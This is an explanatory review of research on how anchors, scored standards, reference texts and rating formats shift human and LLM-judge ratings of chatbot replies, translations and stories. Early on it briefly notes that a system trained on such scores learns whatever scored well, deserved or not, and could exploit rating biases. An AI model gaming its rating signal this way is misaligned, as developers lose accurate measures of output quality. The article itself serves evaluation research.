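# How earlier numbers, examples and scales shift numeric ratings of AI outputs

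## What a numeric rating measures and what can move it

A numeric rating is a number that a judge gives an AI output, such as an answer to a question, a translation, a story or a clip of synthetic speech, to express how good it is. The judge may be a person or a large language model instructed to score AI outputs, which engineers call an LLM judge.

Most rating tasks use one of a few formats. A Likert-type scale is a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, often with a word like "poor" or "excellent" attached to each point. Researchers who test synthetic speech collect such ratings from listeners and average them into a mean opinion score (MOS). A 0-to-100 scale works the same way with finer steps, often as a slider on a screen. Magnitude estimation has no fixed endpoints. The rater sees a standard item with a fixed value, say 100, and may give the other items any number in proportion to it.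 An item that seems twice as good gets 200, and one that seems half as good gets 50.

Developers use numeric ratings to rank systems, to train them, and to decide which outputs to accept. To rank systems, an evaluator averages each system's ratings and compares the averages, so only the differences between systems matter. Training depends on more than these differences. A developer may use the ratings directly as a reward, or fit a second model to predict them, and the system in training then learns to produce whatever scored well, whether or not it deserved the score. The absolute level matters when a developer sets an acceptance threshold, the score above which an output is released, kept or rewarded. With a threshold of 4, an answer that averages 3.8 fails, but any change in the rating procedure that adds 0.3 to every score will let the same answer through.

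### Quality, leniency and noise

A simple model separates the things that go into a rating. Suppose one rater scores one item. Then

rating = m + q + l + e

where m is the average over all items and raters, q is how far this item's quality lies above or below that average, and l is the rater's leniency, a habit of scoring everything higher or lower than other raters do. The last term, e, is noise: a lapse of attention, or one rater's dislike of one particular item.

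Each of the three terms after m has a variance, which measures how widely it spreads. Write Vq for the variance of quality across items, Vl for the variance of leniency across raters and Ve for the variance of the noise. If the terms are independent of one another, the variance of a single rating is the sum of the three. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of that sum that comes from differences between items:

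ICC = Vq / (Vq + Vl + Ve)

At an ICC of 1, all raters give any one item the same score. Near 0, an item's score depends very little on which item it is. Averaging several raters' scores for each item divides both Vl and Ve by the number of raters, so averages are more reliable than single scores. Some versions of the ICC leave Vl out of the denominator because a rater who is equally harsh on every system doesn't change the ranking. That is reasonable when every rater scores every system, but it is a poor guide when different raters see different systems or when an item has to clear a threshold.

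The following figures, invented for illustration, show how the ICC responds to changes in the rating task.

| Situation | Vq | Vl | Ve | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All raters equally lenient | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Items much closer in quality | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Every rating raised by half a point | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
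| Shared bias that varies by item (variance 0.25) | 0.50 + 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Designers train raters on scored samples because of cases like the second row. This training can raise the ICC by bringing lenient and harsh raters closer together. The third row has the same raters as the first, with the same habits and carefulness, but the ICC is two thirds lower because the items hardly differ. A low ICC can therefore result from the items, so ICCs from different collections of items are hard to compare.

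The last two rows matter more when something pushes all raters the same way. A constant push doesn't change any variance, so the ICC cannot detect it. A push that differs from item to item, as when every rater sees the same earlier score beside each item, adds to the differences between items, and the formula counts the added variance as quality. The ICC rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the share of the variance that comes from quality falls from 0.50 to 0.40 (0.50 out of a total that is now 1.25), so the ratings are more consistent but less informative. A high ICC shows that the raters respond to something in common, which may be the item or something printed next to it.

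### Two meanings of "anchor"

Psychologists and designers of rating tasks use the word "anchor" for nearly opposite things. In psychology, a numeric anchor is a number seen before or during a judgment that pulls the judgment toward itself, whether or not it carries information. It is a source of error, at least when the number is arbitrary. Designers supply anchors on purpose, as fixed points that help different raters mean the same thing by a 4. These can be rubric anchors (written descriptions of what earns a given score) or calibration examples (sample outputs shown to raters with the scores they are supposed to deserve). A reference response, which is a good answer shown beside the output, serves a similar purpose but may not have its own score.

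The two meanings overlap in practice. A calibration example marked "5" gives the rater useful information about the standard and also exposes them to the number 5. Designers hope the information will remove arbitrary differences between raters. But seeing the number may move scores in ways unrelated to quality, and a system trained on those scores could learn to exploit this.

A reference point can shift a rating toward itself, which is called assimilation, or away from itself, which is called contrast. Suppose a rater would give an answer 3 out of 5 when seeing it alone. If the rater first sees a different answer with a score of 5 and then gives the target answer 3.5, the rating has assimilated. If the excellent answer makes the target look worse and the rater gives it 2.5, that is contrast. Contrast also occurs with lifted weights, where a moderate weight feels light after a heavy one.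 A designer who adds a reference point has to find out which way it shifts ratings. A scored example could in principle do both, with its score shifting ratings toward it and its quality shifting them away.

### The anchoring effect and its record

The psychological sense of "anchor" goes back to a 1974 article in *Science* by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. A difference of 55 points in an obviously irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points, a little over a third as much. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

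Many well-known findings in psychology have shrunk or vanished when other laboratories repeated them. Anchoring on a number that people explicitly consider has held up very well. In 2014 Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reported a project known as Many Labs, which ran 13 effects from the literature on 6,344 participants in 36 separate samples. They took four anchoring questions from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States. Participants who read that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet estimated about 11,800 feet on average, and those who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet estimated about 34,500. (The mountain is about 29,000 feet high.)

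Each of the four questions produced a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in all 36 samples. The effect sizes ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The original study's figure was 0.93, so Klein and colleagues count anchoring among the effects that the original work underestimated. The comparison is loose because, as they point out, the 0.93 is an average over 15 questions from a design that tested the same people twice, while the replication compared separate groups. They also computed an ICC, treating psychological effects as the rated items. The ICC was 0.75 for differences between effects and only 0.005 for differences between samples, so the results depended a good deal on which effect a laboratory studied and hardly at all on where it was studied.

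The anchors in Many Labs were true statements, so some movement toward them is defensible. Someone with no idea how high Everest is learns at least a little from a bound. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, suggests that it matters whether the anchor is informative. The average effect is large (0.825 on a measure close to Cohen's d) and stays large after correction for publication bias. But it is smaller or absent when the number is random or comes from a different dimension than the judgment, when people have incentives to be accurate, and when they merely happen to see the number. Results also vary widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

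Meta-analyses compare studies that differ in many ways, so they are weak at isolating what makes an effect larger or smaller. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports preregistered experimental tests of such factors with 1,968 participants. Anchoring effects were larger when anchors were more extreme and when people encountered them while mentally occupied with something else. The second result is a concern for rating work, where people often judge long batches of text with divided attention.

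The evidence is much weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that are present but that people aren't asked to consider. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich asked 207 participants to predict what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called P97 and 51.9% when it was called P17. Klein and colleagues' *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated the experiment with 6,826 participants and got averages of 49.87% and 48.98%. The effect size was 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original, and was not distinguishable from zero. The original study used paper so that the number keys on a keyboard could not interfere. Eleven of the replication sites also used paper, and there the tiny difference went in the opposite direction. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020), Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo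 ran three more studies with similar methods and found clear ordinary anchoring but no significant incidental effect. They conclude that anchoring requires explicit thinking about the number.

For AI ratings, this is a reason to worry less about stray digits, such as an item's serial number or a year mentioned in an answer, and more about numbers the rater has to use, such as a score attached to a sample answer or a previous score to confirm or change.

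*Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) reports an experiment that is closer to a rating task than trivia questions are, and that has a best answer. The 246 participants saw a slider representing the whole range of quality, with an interval marked on it. No numbers appeared on the screen. The true quality was equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, and participants earned more the closer their rating was to it, so the best choice was the middle of the interval. In some conditions, participants started from a suggested rating, which they could accept or change. The suggestion was the top end of the slider, the bottom end, or the average rating their group of five had given in the previous round. That average had no bearing on the new item, because the intervals in successive rounds were independent.

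A suggestion at the top of the scale raised ratings, and so did the group average, chiefly when it was high. A suggestion at the bottom had no more effect than no suggestion. Participants who had no suggestion also rated above the middle, but people who did the same task as a plain slider exercise did not. People seem to rate more generously when they are rating a product, and the high suggestions added to this effect. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf mention earlier field and laboratory studies of job performance ratings in which low anchors were also weaker than high ones. If this asymmetry carries over to AI outputs, a misplaced reference point will inflate scores more easily than it deflates them. However, the participants judged marked intervals rather than text or speech.

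### Why a number moves a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect by insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the given number, moves toward a plausible answer and stops too early. The starting number can also come from the person's own partial calculation. In one of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. People who begin multiplying from the left get a larger partial result from the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both well below the correct answer of 40,320.

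If people stop adjusting too early, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized that prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) and tested it in four studies with 898 participants, but could not confirm it. They recommend discarding the model in its current form, though they still think some better model of adjustment is the most promising direction for research. The anchoring effect disappeared in two of the four studies, which replaced the usual numerical answer with a visual scale or a choice between two options.

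A second account, the selective accessibility model of Mussweiler and Strack, attributes the effect to memory. To answer whether the Eiffel Tower is higher or lower than 800 metres, a person considers whether it might be about that high. Facts that fit this possibility (it towers over Paris, it was once the world's tallest structure) then come to mind more easily, so the person's estimate draws on one-sided evidence. The model explains why an anchor can still have an influence a week later, as Mussweiler found in 2001. But the evidence for it is mixed. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Harris and colleagues that reports failures to replicate one of the model's key results.

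The third account, scale distortion, was proposed by Frederick and Mochon in 2012. It holds that the anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean but not the person's impression of the object. After thinking about 800 metres, a person finds 200 metres small, and so picks a larger number to express the same impression of the tower. One piece of supporting evidence is that estimating a raccoon's weight shifts a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, although the first gives no information about the second. The effect usually does not spread to judgments on a different scale.

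Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, reports an experiment that counts against scale distortion as a general explanation of anchoring. If an anchor distorts the scale only temporarily, other numbers on the same scale should erase the distortion. For each of 13 objects, 512 participants generated a random number from 1 to 1,000 with a simulated slot machine and said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They then estimated all 13 sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Estimates still rose by about 234 metres across the full range of random numbers. The participant's own previous estimate had at most about a seventh of that influence, and the evidence for it was shaky. Bahník concedes that people may have remembered their first impressions or the anchors themselves, and that scale distortion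 explains the influence of one estimate on the next better than its rivals do.

Scale distortion is the most important of the three for ratings, even if it plays only a minor role in trivia questions. Everest has a definite height in feet, so a reference book can correct someone who says 34,500. But nothing outside the scale determines how good an answer must be to earn a 70. The rater has to decide that, and any number in the task can influence the decision. Suppose a rater finds an answer decent and would normally give it 70. If the rater has just considered a 95, 70 may seem too low for a decent answer, and the rater gives it 78. The rater's opinion of the answer has not changed, and the rater would still make the same choice between it and a rival.

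Under selective recall, by contrast, a high number would draw the rater's attention to the answer's merits, so the rater would think better of the answer and also choose it more often in a direct comparison. An evaluator can therefore distinguish selective recall from a shift in how the rater uses the scale by collecting choices between pairs alongside the scores. If an anchor changes the scores but not the choices, the rater is using the scale differently. Anchoring disappeared in Röseler and colleagues' visual and two-option tasks, which would fit that pattern, although they designed those tasks to allow faster answers, not to test this point.

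The effect of an anchor on ratings depends on which raters saw it and with which items. If every rater sees the same anchor with every item and all scores rise equally, the ranking stays the same, but some items that used to fail an acceptance threshold now pass. If the anchors differ between items or systems, the ranking is distorted too, and adding raters doesn't help because their shared shift does not average out. Reference points are useful because raters can otherwise interpret the scale differently. Raters who would each have given 70 a different meaning can adopt a common one, if the reference point defines that meaning and does so equally for every item.

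## A model answer worth 100: an experiment on chatbot ratings

Magnitude estimation depends heavily on its standard item, because only that item gives the raters' numbers a common unit. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) found that this format can make people more consistent when they rate computer-generated text. Two years later, a group at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte asked whether the raters agreed because the format helped them judge the text or because they all saw the same number.

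Novikova and colleagues took the first hundred outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and collected ratings from three crowdworkers per output. They compared a 6-point Likert scale, plain magnitude estimation with a reference sentence as the standard item, and RankME, a method they introduced. RankME kept the reference sentence and had workers score the competing outputs relative to one another.

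When workers judged each criterion in a separate task, the ICC for overall quality was 0.41 with the Likert scale, 0.60 with plain magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. For naturalness the figures were 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42. But the methods were about equal on informativeness (whether the sentence gives all the useful facts in the data), and when one task covered all the criteria, the Likert scale did best on it, with 0.93 against 0.59 for plain magnitude estimation and 0.72 for RankME.

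Both versions of magnitude estimation included the reference sentence and its number. No group used an open-ended scale without them, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the scale from the influence of the reference.

### With and without the standard

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) recruited 77 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave each 50 sets of chatbot outputs. Each set contained a short Reddit exchange and three replies to it, one from each of three chatbots that the researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. Workers used magnitude estimation to score the replies for readability (whether they were fluent, grammatical and easy to understand) and coherence (whether they were relevant to the topic and context of the conversation).

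About half the workers also saw a standard response, the reply a person had written in the original conversation, with a value of 100 for both readability and coherence. Some workers answered both questions on one screen, and others answered them on separate screens. The researchers randomly assigned workers to the four combinations of standard response (shown or not) and layout.

| Layout | Workers without / with standard | Mean rating without | Mean rating with | Difference |
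| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 18 / 22 | 58.92 | 72.94 | +14.02 |
| One question per screen | 18 / 19 | 61.25 | 69.02 | +7.77 |

Ratings moved about a third of the way from the unanchored mean toward 100 on one screen, and about a fifth of the way on separate screens. Readability moved more than coherence. On one screen, readability rose from 64.97 to 83.13 and coherence from 52.89 to 62.74.

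If the acceptance threshold were 65, the average reply would pass with the standard on screen and fail without it, in both layouts. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports that the organisers of a competition between text generators used *RankME*'s method only to rank the systems. The standard leaves a ranking unchanged if it shifts every system's ratings equally, but the means in the chatbot experiment pool all three chatbots, so they do not show whether the shift was equal.

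### Bias or a common unit

Santhanam and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as anchoring bias, but the instructions of magnitude estimation tell raters to use the standard. If a reply seems 73% as good as the human one, then 73 is the right answer. Workers without a standard had to make up their own unit. Their averages of around 60 suggest that many of them imagined a scale from 0 to 100, but others could have used a different scale. There is therefore little reason to treat the unanchored 58.92 as the true score that the anchor distorted.

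One of the paper's side analyses fits this suspicion. Santhanam and colleagues split each group into workers who took less than the average time and workers who took more. (Their two tables give different sizes for some of these subgroups. Only the sizes used here reproduce the overall means.)

| Layout and speed | Without standard | With standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One screen, faster workers | 71.19 (11 workers) | 73.53 (11) |
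| One screen, slower workers | 39.65 (7) | 72.35 (11) |
| Separate screens, faster workers | 61.96 (14) | 64.02 (14) |
| Separate screens, slower workers | 58.75 (4) | 83.00 (5) |

Slower workers produced nearly all of the difference between ratings with and without the standard. The group with the lowest mean had only seven of these slower workers. If four of them had averaged 64, and the other three had used a ten-point scale and averaged 7, their mean would have been about 40. This is a guess, but anyone can check it against the individual ratings, which the researchers have put online.

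Another possibility is that slower workers studied the standard more carefully and so were more influenced by it. Splitting workers by speed can't settle this, because the standard itself slowed people down. On one screen, workers took 66 minutes on average with the standard and about 55 without it. The slow workers in the two conditions may therefore be different kinds of people, even though workers were randomly assigned to conditions.

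The researchers also looked at whether workers had evaluated chatbot conversations before. On one screen, experienced workers gave much higher ratings with the standard than without it (74.41 against 38.36), while inexperienced workers differed little. On separate screens, the pattern reversed. The one-screen groups included only four experienced workers with the standard and five without it. These groups are too small to subdivide, so such a reversal is to be expected.

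### What a low anchor would have shown

The standard combined a number with a text. The 100 may have pulled ratings up while contrast with the well-written human reply pushed them down, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. The experiment measured only the net result. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the number or the text caused the effect, and they planned an extension to test the two separately.

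They also used only one value, which was higher than the ratings people gave without it. Ratings went up, but anything that made workers more generous would have had the same effect. To show that the number pulls ratings toward itself, an experimenter would have to give another group the same human reply with a lower number, such as 50, because the explanations then predict different results. The figures below are calculated from the one-screen means.

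| What the standard does | Mean rating if the human reply is worth 100 | Mean rating if the same reply is worth 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It supplies the unit, and raters keep to the proportions | 73 | 36 |
| Its number pulls ratings a third of the way from 59 toward itself | 73 | 56 |
| Only its text affects ratings | 73 | 73 |

The first result would mean that magnitude estimation works as designed, since dividing each rating by the value of the standard would give 0.73 both times. The second would clearly show bias. Dividing 56 by 50 gives 1.12, so the chatbots would seem to write better than the person only because the experimenter had changed the person's score. The third would mean that workers had ignored the number. Real raters would probably fall between these cases, and a low number may affect ratings less than a high one, as it did in Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's slider experiment.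 Testing several values for the standard would be safer than testing two.

An earlier experiment by two of the three researchers comes closest to testing a second value. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) gave 40 workers a standard fixed at 100 and another 40 a standard whose value changed from item to item, because a formula calculated it from the text. Workers agreed more when the value was fixed, with an ICC of 0.95 compared with 0.83 for readability, and 0.92 compared with 0.81 for coherence. But the second group also had a harder task, because they had to rescale their judgments for every item, and Santhanam and Shaikh do not report mean ratings that would show whether low numbers lowered the scores.

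### How much the raters agreed

Santhanam and colleagues' (2020) other main claim is that the standard makes raters more consistent. The table's second and third columns give the reported ICCs. The last two columns, explained below, give the corresponding reliability of a single worker.

| Layout and question | ICC without standard | ICC with standard | One worker, without | One worker, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
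| One screen, readability | 0.74 | 0.921 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| One screen, coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Separate screens, readability | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Separate screens, coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's score or the reliability of an average over all the raters, and the second is usually much higher. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, show this with a well-known collection of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity. The ICC is 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of 13. If k is the number of raters, the Spearman–Brown formula connects the two:

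ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Santhanam and colleagues do not name the form they used, but it must be the average, because they report an ICC of −0.88 for one subgroup of seven workers. A single-rater ICC is roughly the average correlation between pairs of raters, and with seven raters it can't be much lower than −1/6, since they can't all disagree completely with one another. The averaged form has no lower limit. The 0.921 in the table also fits an average over 22 workers. The formula would then predict about 0.85 for 11 workers, and when the researchers split those 22 into two groups of 11, the ICCs were 0.86 and 0.83.

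The ICCs in the table therefore depend on the number of raters. This explains little of the difference between the main groups, which are similar in size. With 18 workers, the 0.921 would have been about 0.91. The number of raters matters more when interpreting how high the ICCs are. A single worker who could see the standard had a reliability of only about 0.35, even though an ICC of 0.921 suggests near-perfect agreement.

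Agreement was higher with the standard in three of the four comparisons. The exception is readability on separate screens, where the ICC fell from 0.874 to 0.835. The drop is small and the table has no confidence intervals, so it could easily be chance. The largest gain, for coherence on separate screens, is due largely to an unusually low starting point of 0.151. The 18 workers behind that figure had agreed well on readability. Another 18 workers without a standard, who rated coherence on the same screen as readability, reached 0.76, which is higher than the 0.727 achieved with the standard on separate screens. The −0.88 comes from the seven members of the low-agreement group who had evaluated conversations before. The other eleven reached 0.46. Perhaps a few people misunderstood the question.

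The shared screen may have helped for a reason unrelated to coherence. Novikova and colleagues found that people who rate several criteria in one task tend to give them similar scores. On their Likert scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 when people rated both in one task and about zero when the ratings were collected in separate tasks. Workers who are unsure whether a reply is coherent may score its coherence by how readable it is, and if several do this, they will appear to agree about coherence.

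The standard could have a similar effect, more through the human reply than through the number 100, because only the reply differed from item to item. Workers can score the chatbots' replies by how closely they resemble the human one, and if they all do this, their ratings will agree. But most remarks on Reddit have many good replies, so a relevant reply that takes a different direction would lose points. The experiment does not show how much of the added agreement came from this comparison and how much from a better understanding of the question.

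### Replication and newer systems

Santhanam and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and did not preregister it. There appears to be no published replication of the comparison with and without a standard, nor a published version of the planned extension. Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues at Tilburg University did repeat the 2019 experiment in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (2022), using the same items and about 40 new workers for each method.

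The reproduction's results weaken the case for a scored standard. The original study found lower agreement with a Likert scale than with the standard fixed at 100. In the reproduction, the Likert scale had the higher ICCs, at 0.90 for readability and 0.94 for coherence, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for the fixed standard.

Braggaar and colleagues also checked whether the same replies received similar average scores in both studies. For readability, the correlation was only 0.39 with the fixed standard, compared with 0.64 with the Likert scale. For coherence, it was 0.77 with the fixed standard and 0.82 with the Likert scale. The original study's averaged ICC of 0.95 should mean that 40 new workers would give almost the same averages for readability, but they did not, even though they saw the same standard with the same number. The two studies recruited from different platforms, which may explain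 part of the difference.

Another part may come from how the original researchers processed the ratings. Braggaar and colleagues could not reproduce one step, which they thought converted the magnitude estimates into ranks. The 2019 figures are consistent with that guess. Santhanam and Shaikh report one ICC that counts differences in leniency as disagreement and one that ignores them, and the two are identical for magnitude estimation. This happens when all raters have about the same average, which ranking guarantees but free numbers do not. If the researchers treated the 2020 ratings the same way, their ICCs can't show whether the standard made harsh and lenient workers rate more alike, which is the main reason to use a standard.

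The chatbots in these experiments were small recurrent networks from before 2020, of a type known for dull, generic replies, so a human reply could reasonably be set at 100. The same Reddit comment might often be worse than a current language model's reply. Raters who followed the instructions would then have to give scores above 100, and an anchoring effect would pull those scores down. ICCs may also be lower if current systems are closer to one another in quality. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a recent evaluation of medical answers, the ICC for relevance was 0.154 for a single rater and only 0.353 for the average of three raters.

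## A reference text beside the output: machine translation and story writing

In the chatbot experiment, the human reply came with a score of 100. Evaluators of machine translation have long shown raters a human text without a score. A rater judging a translation from Chinese should be able to read Chinese, but such raters are scarce and expensive. Evaluators therefore often replace the Chinese sentence with a professional's English translation, called the reference, and ask how much of its meaning the machine's version conveys, so that raters need only read English well.

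As with the Reddit replies, many answers can be good but the rater sees only one reference, so raters may mark down good translations that are worded differently from it. Two studies looked for this bias in the same 100 machine translations and reached opposite conclusions.

### Four references for the same translations

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, used a collection of Chinese news sentences with four English translations of each, by four teams of professionals. These translations differ a good deal, averaging only 0.33 against one another on Meteor, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 of how many similar words two texts have in a similar order. The researchers chose 100 sentences for which the machine output resembled some references much more than others. This choice makes any effect of the reference more likely to appear,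 so its size may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

Twenty-five judges rated all 100 outputs for how much of the meaning they expressed, on a five-point scale from 1 ("None") to 5 ("All"). Twenty were native English speakers who worked as translators or had degrees in language-related fields. They formed four groups of five, and each group saw a different team's references. The other five could read Chinese and saw the source sentence instead of a reference.

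If the reference affects ratings, judges who see the same one should agree more than judges who see different ones. Fomicheva and Specia measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. They averaged kappa over 20 randomly drawn pairs of judges of each kind and repeated this 100 times. The average was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references and 0.190 for pairs who saw the Chinese source. Weighted kappa, which treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, was 0.373, 0.330 and 0.336 for these three groups, in that order. The reported confidence intervals for same and different references did not overlap.

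The groups also gave different average ratings, although they rated identical outputs. The last column gives BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap in word sequences between the outputs and the reference.

| Reference shown | Mean rating (1 to 5) | BLEU (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| Team 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| Team 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| Team 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Fomicheva and Specia conclude that the reference strongly biases annotators, and they recommend rating translations against the source text.

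### Where the first analysis goes wrong

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reexamined the published data and code in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Their first objection is to the confidence intervals, which came from a procedure resembling bootstrap resampling, a standard way to estimate how much an average could vary by chance. In bootstrap resampling, a researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement (so the same pair of judges can come up twice), and recalculates the average. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

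The original code departed from this method in four ways. Its intervals, reported as 99% intervals, covered a much smaller share of the resampled averages. It drew 50 samples, although the article reports 100. It put 20 pairs in each sample instead of all those available (40 for the same reference and 150 for different references), and it sampled without replacement. When Ma and colleagues corrected only the first error and used the less demanding 95% level, the two intervals overlapped. They still overlapped after all four corrections.

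The second objection is that averages can hide differences between individual pairs, so the researchers also compared the pairs' kappas. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair. This is nearly the same as the 12% found both when comparing same-reference pairs with each other and when comparing different-reference pairs with each other.

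Their third objection is to the group means. The highest and lowest differ by 0.76, but the average ratings of judges who saw the same reference differed by up to 0.97. Ma and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences between group means to the references, since ordinary differences in leniency could explain them.

### Which conclusions survive

The first objection removes the statistical support for the claim about agreement, but it does not show that the effect is zero, because two 95% intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the averages is significant. The corrected analysis also treats pairs of judges as independent, although all 190 pairs come from the same 20 people and one judge with unusual ratings affects 19 of them. Resampling judges would probably give even wider intervals.

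Comparing the individual kappas adds little evidence. Each kappa is based on only 100 sentences and could easily be off by 0.1, so this test was unlikely to detect an average difference of 0.034.

The third objection is the weakest because it compares the average ratings of single judges with averages over five judges, which vary much less. Within the four groups, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 between judges who share a reference. Averages over five such judges would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the highest and lowest of four such averages would typically differ by about 0.3. A gap of 0.76 would arise by chance only 1% to 2% of the time. This rough calculation assumes random assignment, but Fomicheva and Specia say only that they divided the judges into groups.

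So the choice of reference probably did change the level of the scores, which would matter for an acceptance threshold. The evidence for strong bias is much weaker. Judges who shared a reference reached a kappa of only 0.197, so most of the disagreement had nothing to do with which reference they saw. There is also little sign that outputs scored higher because they resembled the reference. Ratings were highest with Team 4's references, which overlapped least with the outputs, and lowest with Team 1's, which overlapped almost the most. Four references provide only weak evidence, but this pattern runs against the proposed explanation.

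One of the original study's examples suggests a different mechanism. The machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while those whose reference was "However, not everything is up to you to decide" gave it 2.0. Fomicheva and Specia treat the references as carrying the same message, but "not everything" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control". Raters who followed the instructions therefore had a reason to mark the output down. Telling them to ignore differences in wording would not fix this, because the problem is using one translator's interpretation in place of the source.

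### A corrected version as the reference

Ma and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which Mechanical Turk workers rated the same machine translations twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against a post-edit. To make the post-edits, professional translators corrected each machine translation while seeing the source sentence but no reference. A post-edit differs from the output only where the output is wrong, so a good translation can't lose points for unusual wording. The workers used a 0-to-100 scale, and the researchers averaged at least 15 ratings per translation.

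If raters reward resemblance to the reference, some translations should score high against the ordinary reference and low against the post-edit, while good translations with unusual wording should score low against the ordinary reference and high against the post-edit. Very few translations showed either pattern. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese-English translations and 0.854 for 70 English-Spanish ones. BLEU, which rewards overlap by design, correlated with the post-edit ratings at only 0.399 and 0.588.

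Each language pair had one clear exception. In the Chinese-English set, the reference contained a mistake. In the English-Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man", which the machine translated as "Un hombre sencillo" and the reference as "Un hombre sincero". Ma and colleagues consider both translations correct, but the first means roughly "a simple man" and the second "a sincere man". In both cases the raters compared the texts correctly, but the reference misled them.

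This experiment is better evidence than the reanalysis, and it makes a large bias toward similar wording unlikely, at least for these translations. It could not detect whether a reference makes everyone stricter, the one effect the 2016 data still support, because the researchers rescaled each worker's scores to remove differences in level, and correlations ignore such differences anyway. The systems were also far from perfect, with translations averaging about 2.4 out of 5 in the first study. A mild bias does little harm when outputs differ widely in quality, but it could decide the order of several excellent systems.

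### Human stories beside machine stories

Translation raters can refer to the source text, but story raters have only the prompt, so they have more need of an example of a good story. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested the effect of showing raters such an example in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*.

They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum for creative writing. For each prompt they had one story by a forum user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they had trained further on the forum's stories. They cut all the stories to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. In some experiments, workers saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories. In another, workers saw and rated both stories for a prompt in the same task. Every experiment used new workers.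 Three English teachers also rated all the stories, the human ones first and the GPT-2 ones a week later, and did not know that a machine had written the second set.

Each cell below gives the mean for human stories, then the mean for GPT-2 stories. Workers rated the human stories alone on three different days, and the first column averages those three results.

| Criterion | Workers, separate tasks | Workers, both stories in one task | Teachers, separate tasks |
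| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 3.95 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 3.82 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| Coherence | 4.03 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 4.38 / 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.63 / 3.44 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.82 / 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.51 / 3.42 | 3.48 / 2.99 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Karpinska and colleagues conclude that workers who see only GPT-2 stories or only human-written ones cannot reliably distinguish the two through their ratings. The result depended on the day the human stories were rated. GPT-2 scored significantly lower on coherence and relevance when compared with the first day's ratings, but only on coherence when compared with the third day's. When workers saw both kinds of story, GPT-2 scored significantly lower on everything except grammar.

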